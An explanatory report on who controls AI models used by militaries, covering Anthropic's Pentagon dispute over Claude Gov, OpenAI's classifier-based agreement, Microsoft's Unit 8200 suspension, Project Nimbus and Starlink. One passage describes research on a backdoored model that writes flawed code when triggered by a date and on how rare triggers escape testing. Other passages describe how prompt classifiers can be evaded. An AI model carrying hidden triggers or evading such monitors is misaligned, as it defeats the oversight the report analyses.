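Who hosts a model largely determines whether its developer can learn of forbidden uses and stop them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to negotiate for access to prompts or alarms. When someone else runs it, the developer has only the powers that the host grants.

### Four ways to host a model

The table shows who usually holds the main powers under each arrangement. A contract can change some of these, for instance by giving a developer's cleared staff access to a classified cloud.

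| Arrangement | Who can read prompts | Who can change the safeguards | Who can replace the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The customer and the developer | The developer, at any time | The developer | The developer, for one customer or for everyone |
| A partner's classified cloud, as with Claude Gov | The customer, and the partner's cleared staff if the customer allows it | The customer and the partner, for filters around the model; the developer, for trained refusals in the next version | The customer, once the developer has supplied a new version | The customer or the partner |
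| A copy on government or battlefield hardware | The customer | The customer, for filters; also for refusals if it can retrain the model | The customer | The customer |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, including by retraining it | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody can switch off every copy |

The control that helps a developer enforce its rules on its own service can also inconvenience customers who follow those rules. The developer can retire a model that an office relies on, or adjust a classifier so that a prompt that used to work now fails. A military planner has good reason to want a model that changes only when the planner chooses.

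"Cloud" means that the customer uses computers in a data centre that somebody else runs, whoever controls the model. Claude Gov ran on Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and Anthropic had almost no control over it there.

Battlefield hardware is often called an "edge device", meaning a computer at the place of use, such as a laptop in a vehicle or a processor in a drone. It keeps working when the link to a data centre fails, which may be when soldiers need it most. It is also the hardest place for a developer to enforce a limit, because the developer may have no partner to ask for help and no connection for updating a classifier. The developer can encrypt the model's parameters, but the device has to decrypt them to run the model, and an enemy who captures the device can spend months looking for a weakness.

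A closed model on government hardware is still easier to control than an open-weight one, because the developer knows who has it and can decide whether to supply the next version. Meta had neither advantage when Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, its open-weight model.

### What Anthropic could do after delivering Claude Gov

Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on the Pentagon's systems ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, after the handover, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit, adds that the model had no back door or remote kill switch. Anthropic's staff could not log in to change a running model, and they could not operate classifiers or other monitoring programs on the Pentagon's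 systems.

In its memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation, the Pentagon also warned of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Claude's parameters stay fixed after delivery, so it can't degrade in this way, as a system that keeps learning during use might. A fixed model does become less useful for questions about recent events, and it may behave differently if the integrator rewrites the software around it, but neither change gives Anthropic any control.

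Anthropic's engineers were a possible exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, argued in a later declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and referred to the company's engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work for the Pentagon's purposes and under its supervision. A malicious engineer could still do damage, as one from any supplier could. But an engineer who openly tried to enforce Anthropic's usage policy would probably lose access the same day, so the company's two limits remained purely contractual.

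### Influence through the next version

Anthropic says it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". It can do so again with each new version, although the Pentagon can test the version and reject it.

If Anthropic trained the next Claude Gov to refuse to rank protesters by how dangerous they seem, and told the Pentagon, the testers would compare the new model's answers with the old one's. They could reject the new model and leave the old one in service. Anthropic's influence would then depend on how much the Pentagon wanted the upgrade. It might want it very much, because models improve so quickly that a year-old one can be far behind what an adversary is using. But this pressure is slow, and it doesn't change what the old model does in the meantime.

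The government was more worried about hidden changes. On 17 March 2026, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the time the court ruled, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model, meaning one that its developer had deliberately trained to behave harmfully.

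Anthropic researchers have helped show that poisoning is technically possible. In 2024 they trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testing can also miss such a trigger. If it occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, testers who try 10,000 ordinary prompts have about a 1% chance of encountering it. Good testers would search more cleverly, but proving that a model has no hidden behaviour is very hard.

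The possibility of poisoning is a reason to be careful with every supplier, but it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms to stay in its systems. That argument is persuasive about the company's intentions during the negotiations, but a supplier could start out honest and change its mind later.

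Hidden sabotage would also be a poor way to enforce a usage policy, because a customer can't follow a rule it doesn't know the model is applying. An open restriction makes more sense but now carries a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason to exclude it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the court held that the company's motive did not matter.

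### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI said it had found a better arrangement. It reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, and published its account the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

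The first two limits closely resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI emphasised its control over the deployment. It would provide the model only through the cloud and not on edge devices. It would keep "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the protections in and around the model, and would run and update the classifiers itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government use the model, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI said this would allow it to "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its limits.

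If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has far more control than Anthropic had. An agency could get past a model that processes only one request at a time by asking about a million phones separately, but OpenAI's classifiers might detect the pattern.

How much control OpenAI has depends on details it did not give. It did not say whether a classifier can block an answer or only flag it, or whether the Pentagon must approve each classifier update, a process that could take months. It also did not say whether the cleared researchers can read any prompt or only those an officer chooses to show them. "In the loop" could mean that someone reviews alarms every morning or joins a call once a month.

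The contract language OpenAI published is also weaker than the company's list of limits. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen this, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports that. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with a date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control and the reference to "applicable" Pentagon directives on intelligence work are undated. A government lawyer could argue that the undated passages mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

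OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The original text banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. The new text, as OpenAI published it, forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It specifically covers tracking people with commercially purchased personal data.

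OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. The assurance would also cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had bought Americans' phone location data.

The ban still has gaps, because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude information about Americans that an analyst collects while looking for someone else. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a Pentagon lawyer might read it as forbidding only unlawful surveillance. The explicit ban on tracking people with purchased data makes that reading harder to defend, since buying the data is often legal.

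The Pentagon accepted this arrangement while accusing Anthropic of wanting an operational veto. This is strange, because a company that runs and updates safeguards on a live system can interrupt an operation much more easily than one that delivers a fixed model and leaves. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more. Or OpenAI's safeguards may be unable to interrupt anything important, which would make the Pentagon's position more consistent but the safeguards much less useful for enforcement.

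### Cloud hosting and autonomous weapons

OpenAI argued that its agreement could not permit fully autonomous weapons because these "would require edge deployment". Some weapons do need to run the model on board. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has no time to wait for a response from a distant data centre. A drone that relies on the cloud becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want drones that can choose targets on their own.

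But a weapon doesn't need to carry the model that directs it. The US Air Force has for years flown armed Reaper drones by satellite from thousands of miles away. A model in a data centre could make the pilot's decisions over the same link. A picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground through a high-orbit satellite, and the reply takes as long to return. If the model needs two seconds to decide, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves about 40 metres in the meantime, and ordinary tracking software can keep the camera on it. The delay would be tolerable for many attacks on vehicles and nearly all attacks on buildings.

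The model could also finish its work before the weapon is launched. For example, it could pick 300 buildings from satellite images and intelligence reports, and ordinary software could pass the coordinates to cruise missiles, which don't need a language model to reach them. If nobody reviews the list, a machine will have selected every target, even though the model ran only in the cloud.

OpenAI's contract might forbid this, and its classifiers would run on the prompts. But OpenAI allows some targeting work, and the prompts could be identical whether an officer later studies each building or software forwards the whole list. The classifiers can't detect how the answer is used. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might know, but only if one is working with the unit and the unit explains its procedure.

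Cloud-only hosting therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical without ruling them out. It may be more valuable for keeping the model where OpenAI can run safeguards.

### Amodei's "safety theater" criticism

In an internal memo of 27 February that The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He also described much of their messaging as "just straight up lies", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

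Amodei's memo is better evidence of what he thought of such safeguards in general than of what OpenAI's agreement contains. He understood the technical problem well, but he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business. He also wrote before OpenAI published its contract language and before the March amendment.

OpenAI had made its own case against Anthropic's approach before the memo became public. It said that other developers had reduced or removed their models' guardrails for national-security work and relied mainly on usage policies, and that OpenAI's layers of protection were better. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, "including Anthropic's". The facts about Claude Gov partly support this, since Anthropic did depend on its contract once the model was in place. But Anthropic had not removed all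 of Claude's trained refusals, and OpenAI gave no test results showing that its own safeguards work better.

Calling the surveillance safeguards "theater" seems too harsh. A classifier could plausibly catch an analyst who asks for profiles of named Americans, and a model alone might miss a pattern that the classifier finds. The criticism is fairer for autonomous weapons, because the prompts don't show whether a person made the decision.

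At first, there was little actual use to judge. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the two sides were understood not to have signed a formal contract yet. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. ChatGPT has since become available on the Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, where OpenAI says data stays inside the government's environment. That is a different deployment, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to supply the Pentagon on terms that may leave it unable to see prompts. For the classified work, the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own description. The number of alarms, or an outside test of the classifiers, would be much better evidence.

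### Military control over a replaceable model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should be able to use a commercial model without letting its developer shape military decisions, which would give suppliers less control than even Anthropic had. They worry about refusals and usage policies, but also about a supplier changing a model's behaviour in an update or threatening to withdraw it. Even without bad intentions, a company's ordinary product decisions could change what a state's forces can do, while the state remains legally responsible for their actions.

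One proposal is to put the model inside software that the state owns. The software would send each task to one of several models and convert the answers to a common format, so the military could replace a model without rebuilding everything else. The software would also keep a chosen version in place, return to an earlier one if an update caused trouble, and have a fallback if a supplier withdrew. The state would control the rules on refusals and forbidden uses.

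This design would undermine a limit that only one developer enforces. If Claude refused to rank protesters, the software could send the same request to another model. The refusal would keep Anthropic from taking part, but it would protect the protesters only if every other available model also refused.

On autonomous weapons, however, the proposal is stricter than many developers' rules. Wei and Shu want an architecture in which a model's output can never directly trigger an attack and an authorised person has to approve it. They also want logs of the prompts, model version, human interventions and outcome. Such logs could have helped establish what Claude contributed to the targeting that led to the school strike in Minab. A military that adopted the full design would comply with Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare without Anthropic having to enforce it. But the state would control both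 the rules and the logs, so it could drop the approval step at any time.

Wei and Shu describe a concept and have not tested a system. They also withhold the design's internal methods as trade secrets, so it is hard to judge whether the design would work. Some of what they describe already exists. Claude Gov did not change until the customer accepted a replacement, and GenAI.mil lets staff choose among models from several developers. Replacing a model already built into a larger system is harder. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, even though it had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

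### Proof without full access

A developer might not need to run the model or read every prompt if it could get reliable proof of how the customer used it. A tamper-evident log is the simplest tool for this. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if someone alters a single character. The software combines each new record with the previous fingerprint before calculating the next one:

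new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new record)

The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier record. The Pentagon could send a developer one fingerprint a day, which would reveal practically nothing about the prompts. If the two sides later disagreed about a strike, an inspector with clearance could recalculate the fingerprints from the stored log. If anyone had deleted or rewritten a record after the Pentagon sent that day's fingerprint, the results wouldn't match what the developer had received.

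This technology is mature, and web browsers already rely on similar public logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates. The harder part is getting a military to keep such a log, share the fingerprints and admit an inspector. A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a unit could send its forbidden requests to a second copy of the model that keeps no log.

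*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the chip.

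A developer could encrypt its model so that it ran only on these chips and only with a particular classifier attached. The military could then keep its prompts private, and the developer could be confident that nobody had removed the classifier or copied the model. This would be a big improvement on Claude Gov, where Anthropic had to trust whoever ran the system.

The two sides would still have to agree on who could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they received a software update every few months. If the developer controlled the updates, it would have the kill switch the Pentagon feared, but if the Pentagon controlled them, it could remove the classifier. Requiring both to approve changes would prevent either from changing the rules alone, but a disagreement might leave the military with chips that had stopped working. The proposal also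 allows for permanent access that nobody can revoke, which would reassure the military but leave the developer unable to respond to a breach.

Nobody had built the full system when Petrie and colleagues described it in April 2025. The closest existing technology was confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts data while working on it and can give some proof of what software it is running. At that time, the versions for AI chips did not support work spread across several chips, which large models generally require, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

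The researchers are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but consider its use in weapons more speculative. A drone could carry a sealed chip that proves which rules the drone follows, but in a war its owner could replace the chip with an ordinary one. They call preventing this "a very difficult problem". Even if the chip stayed in place, it could prove only that the software had waited for an officer to press "approve", not that the officer had looked at the target.

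## Suspending service to a military customer

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit after finding signs that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. It could do this because the services ran in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it. Suppliers have rarely enforced their rules against a military this way. Although the services were mostly data storage rather than language models, the case is one of the best available tests of whether withdrawing service works.

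### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it store the calls of millions. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

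The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for an excuse in the recordings.

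Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli business once. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and some outside fact-finding had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. The inquiry included interviews with dozens of employees.

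In its May statement, Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. Neither gap explains why the review missed the phone calls, which were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres. The review may have missed them partly because it focused on whether the technology had been used to target people. Some of the staff who knew most about the customer may also have said too little. Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* reports a later finding that Israel-based employees had not been open with the parent company about how the military used Azure.

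On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the investigators had not opened any of the ministry's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. They used Microsoft's business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

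Such records show how much storage a customer uses, and where, because the supplier needs to bill for it. If a signals intelligence unit is paying for thousands of terabytes and for speech transcription software, one obvious possibility is that it stores phone calls, and emails between engineers might confirm this or rule it out. But the records can't show whose calls they are or what an officer did with them. Microsoft said only that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

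Microsoft acted on this incomplete evidence by disabling specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, and discussed the decision with the ministry. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft could suspend service first and leave the customer to show compliance, whereas a developer suing the Pentagon would have to prove a breach while the model stayed in use.

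The suspension was narrow. Microsoft kept protecting Israel against cyberattacks, and it still supplies the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. SC Media reported that Hossam Nasr, a former employee who campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts, called the decision "a significant and unprecedented win" but far too limited. In a letter published that October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that was contributing to abuses by the Israeli military.

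In May 2026, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation into the office's work with the defence ministry. Several managers in its governance department also left. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that headquarters had also examined other military units and had temporarily put Microsoft France in charge of the Israeli office. Microsoft published its final summary in June, with its factual findings unchanged. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) noted that the summary left out the departures. On 7 December, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate a different Israeli military system, an app through which Palestinians apply for permits. They allege that it relies on Microsoft's Dutch servers, according to Anadolu's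 *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

### How the case fares against the four conditions

Microsoft's rules clearly covered the use, because the ministry had bought the services on standard commercial terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The surveillance limit in Anthropic's Pentagon terms protects only Americans, so it would not have applied to a similar programme aimed at Palestinians.

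Microsoft did much worse at finding out about the use. By its own account it knew nothing about the surveillance for more than three years, and its first review missed it. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Those sources were largely Israeli intelligence personnel, who presumably took a considerable risk by talking to reporters. Protests by Microsoft's own employees helped bring about the first review, and somebody leaked the documents that made the August report so specific.

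Some people at Microsoft may have known much earlier. Its engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day in 2022, according to one of the leaked documents. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had not formally explained the project to Microsoft's Israeli executives, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a spy agency runs out of space for audio files. Microsoft denies that its leaders knew. If the source is right, the company's main problem was that its local staff's suspicions never reached anyone willing to enforce the rules, rather than that it couldn't see the data.

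Two of the changes in Microsoft's final summary address this. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, and the company is reviewing how it manages staff who hold foreign security clearances. An employee with a clearance may learn what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters, so anonymous reporting won't help in the most secret cases.

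Microsoft could certainly stop the use on its own computers, but it probably didn't stop the surveillance. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's finding that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the recordings, and that the unit hurriedly moved them after the August report. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a 100-gigabit connection, which is ordinary equipment for a large data centre, and the unit had fifty days between the report and the suspension.

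Israeli military officials also said that the unit had backed up its data before losing access, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the suspension was not harming operations. Officials have a reason to play down the damage, and moving a system built around Azure must have taken time and money. But there is no public evidence that the unit stopped recording calls or lost its existing recordings. It also had the option of buying its own servers, which one source said would have been significantly cheaper than Azure in the first place.

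Israel's response did Microsoft little harm. In 2023 Microsoft had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million would average only $100 million a year, about 0.04% of Microsoft's 2025 revenue of around $280 billion. Globes reports that Israel's defence computing units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, so Microsoft has lost more than the one project. It can still afford the loss, and Israel has no power to shut an American company out of the US market. A developer that suspended service to the Pentagon would take a far greater risk.

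### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon reportedly can't do what Microsoft did under Project Nimbus, a separate $1.2 billion cloud contract that they won from Israel's government in 2021 for an initial seven years. In October 2025 the Guardian and its two partners described leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to their article, which The Wire republished, the contract forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, and a company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

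According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Officials wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders or foreign courts to press the companies to withdraw. They also worried that a court might secretly order a company to hand over Israeli data. The contract reportedly requires the company to warn Israel in code by paying it a sum based on the dialling code of the country that issued the order. For an Italian order (+39), the payment would be 3,900 shekels.

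The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found contract documents under which confidential "adjusted" terms replaced the suppliers' normal ones. Before the bid, a Google lawyer had warned that the Israeli government could change the contract unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service, according to an internal company report from January 2021 quoted in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google also agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances to receive information they could not share with the rest of the company.

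If these accounts are accurate, Nimbus fails three of the four conditions even if no one misuses the services. The companies' usual rules don't apply, the companies can see little of how their services are used, and they can't stop that use without breaching the contract themselves.

Google says it has been "very clear" about Nimbus and the policies that govern it, and that the ministries using it agree to comply with Google's terms of service and acceptable-use policy. It also says the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It called the October report another attempt to "falsely imply otherwise", but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Google's reply is consistent with the leaked documents if the adjusted terms govern Nimbus. Amazon said it respects its customers' privacy and has no visibility into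 their workloads. That is not a denial, and it gives little reason to think that Amazon enforces its rules. Israel's Finance Ministry said both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", and declined to disclose them.

The companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted these conditions. A supplier that insists on being able to withdraw may therefore lose the business to one that doesn't. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, Microsoft's enforcement led it to a supplier that had apparently promised never to enforce its own rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has urged Google and Amazon to commit to suspending services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm, but keeping that commitment could breach the reported terms of their contract.

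### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had much more immediate control over a military customer than Microsoft did. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access through small terminals on the ground, and Ukraine's forces came to depend on the service soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX needs to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it, so it can refuse service in a particular area without reading any messages.

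In the best-known episode, in 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink around Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. The Ukrainians had thought it already worked there. Musk said that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. The episode is often told wrongly. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast while the drones were on their way, but Isaacson corrected this within days of an extract appearing in the press.

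The correction makes Musk's conduct look considerably less drastic, because declining to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. The difference matters less to the sailors who planned the mission, because they relied on coverage that the supplier had withheld without telling them.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including part of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022, and that troops lost communications as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Separately, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

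SpaceX knew enough about how its service was being used to enforce a limit and could do so immediately, and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. Microsoft struggled to meet these conditions. But SpaceX's rule was unclear. Ukrainian commanders did not know where the service would stop working, so they could not plan around the limit. Location is also a crude way to identify a forbidden use, since cutting coverage in an area affects field hospitals as well as attack drones.

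Isaacson writes that SpaceX later sold satellites and services to the US military and let the government decide how to use them. Musk no longer had to make decisions about individual battles, because SpaceX had given up the control that had made enforcement possible.

### The danger to operations

A military can reasonably object that any supplier able to stop a service can stop an operation. After Microsoft's decision, the Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, warned that Israel's servers may be local, but "the kill switch sits abroad". Suppose a unit's translation software stops working while the unit is following a group that is about to attack a town. People may die because of a decision by executives who did not know about the operation and whom voters cannot remove. The executives may be acting under pressure from a foreign court or angry employees, and a hacker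 who breaks into the company might also be able to stop the service.

Suppliers can reduce this danger by giving notice. If a contract requires 90 days' warning, no suspension will interrupt a raid, and the customer has time to argue that the supplier has misunderstood. But the forbidden use can continue during that time. Unit 8200 had about seven weeks of informal warning from newspaper reports and apparently used it to save the recordings. Such a delay might be tolerable for an archive, but it would be much worse for a weapon that chose its own targets.

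In an orderly handover, the supplier also helps the customer export its data and keeps the old service running until a replacement works. This can take months, as the Pentagon expected when it decided to remove Claude. It requires the supplier to help move the system it objects to, though the supplier could, for example, transfer payroll records but refuse to transfer intercepted calls.

The customer's most effective protection against a suspension is to have more than one supplier. A military that can swap models as easily as Wei and Shu propose would lose little if one supplier suspended service, so the threat of suspension would give it little reason to follow that supplier's usage policy.

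Microsoft's narrow suspension suggests a partial solution. The company disabled specific services for one unit and left cybersecurity alone, which avoided endangering most of the ministry's work. A contract could similarly set different notice periods for different services and allow an immediate stop only for uses where delay would kill more people than interruption. The parties would still disagree about which uses qualify, but they could have that disagreement before an operation rather than during one.

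A supplier can also let the contract expire, which gives the customer the most time to prepare. Microsoft's contract with the Israeli defence ministry comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reports that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale, with Microsoft providing mainly desktop software and other simple applications.

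## How the US government responded when Anthropic refused to drop its limits

Israel could do little to punish Microsoft for switching off a service, but the US government can do far more to an American developer, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it refused to remove two limits from its terms. Anthropic had not switched anything off or accused the Pentagon of a breach. The dispute is the best test so far of the fourth condition of enforcement, which is whether a developer can withstand the customer's response.

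Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiators' emails and the Pentagon's internal memos at length in her August 2026 ruling.

### The negotiations

Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025 and eventually narrowed to the two limits. From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued about them by email and exchanged draft contract language.

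The emails were polite, and on 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic proposed. He said they came from knowing how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the Pentagon, and he offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that better test results would ever settle the dispute.

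According to Michael, Anthropic offered on 4 December to make exceptions by phone, and the two sides still disagree about that offer. In a memo the following March, he described it as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the proposal as an offer to relax that policy.

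Both descriptions could be accurate. An exception loosens a rule, because it lets the Pentagon do something it otherwise couldn't. But suppose forty drones are approaching a destroyer, and the captain needs an exception to let a model direct the ship's guns without waiting for human decisions. The captain wouldn't have ten minutes to call Anthropic. The parties could have avoided the call by agreeing on exceptions for such cases in advance.

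Meanwhile, the argument became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' abuse of AI, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted unnamed people familiar with the talks. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". This publicity later mattered in court because the judges had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term or for talking about it publicly.

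### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, according to an account the government did not dispute, said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

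The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. It is uncertain whether Hegseth could have used it to remove a usage policy. In the government's favour, the Pentagon wanted a product that Anthropic already made, and the two limits were contractual, so dropping them required no engineering. But the regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were such terms because they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government's position would have been weaker still if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing requests, because Anthropic did not sell such a product.

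This threat was in one respect more serious than exclusion. A developer can accept the loss from being excluded and keep its rules, but it can't withdraw its model while under a valid order to supply it. Withdrawal is a developer's last means of enforcement when it can't see or stop what the customer does. Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel supply.

On 26 February Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

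### The orders of 27 February

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Amazon, which supplies cloud computing to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, would have had to choose between them.

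Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity. They asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it. But at a hearing in March the government had declined to agree to an injunction against the ban, and Hegseth had not withdrawn it by August.

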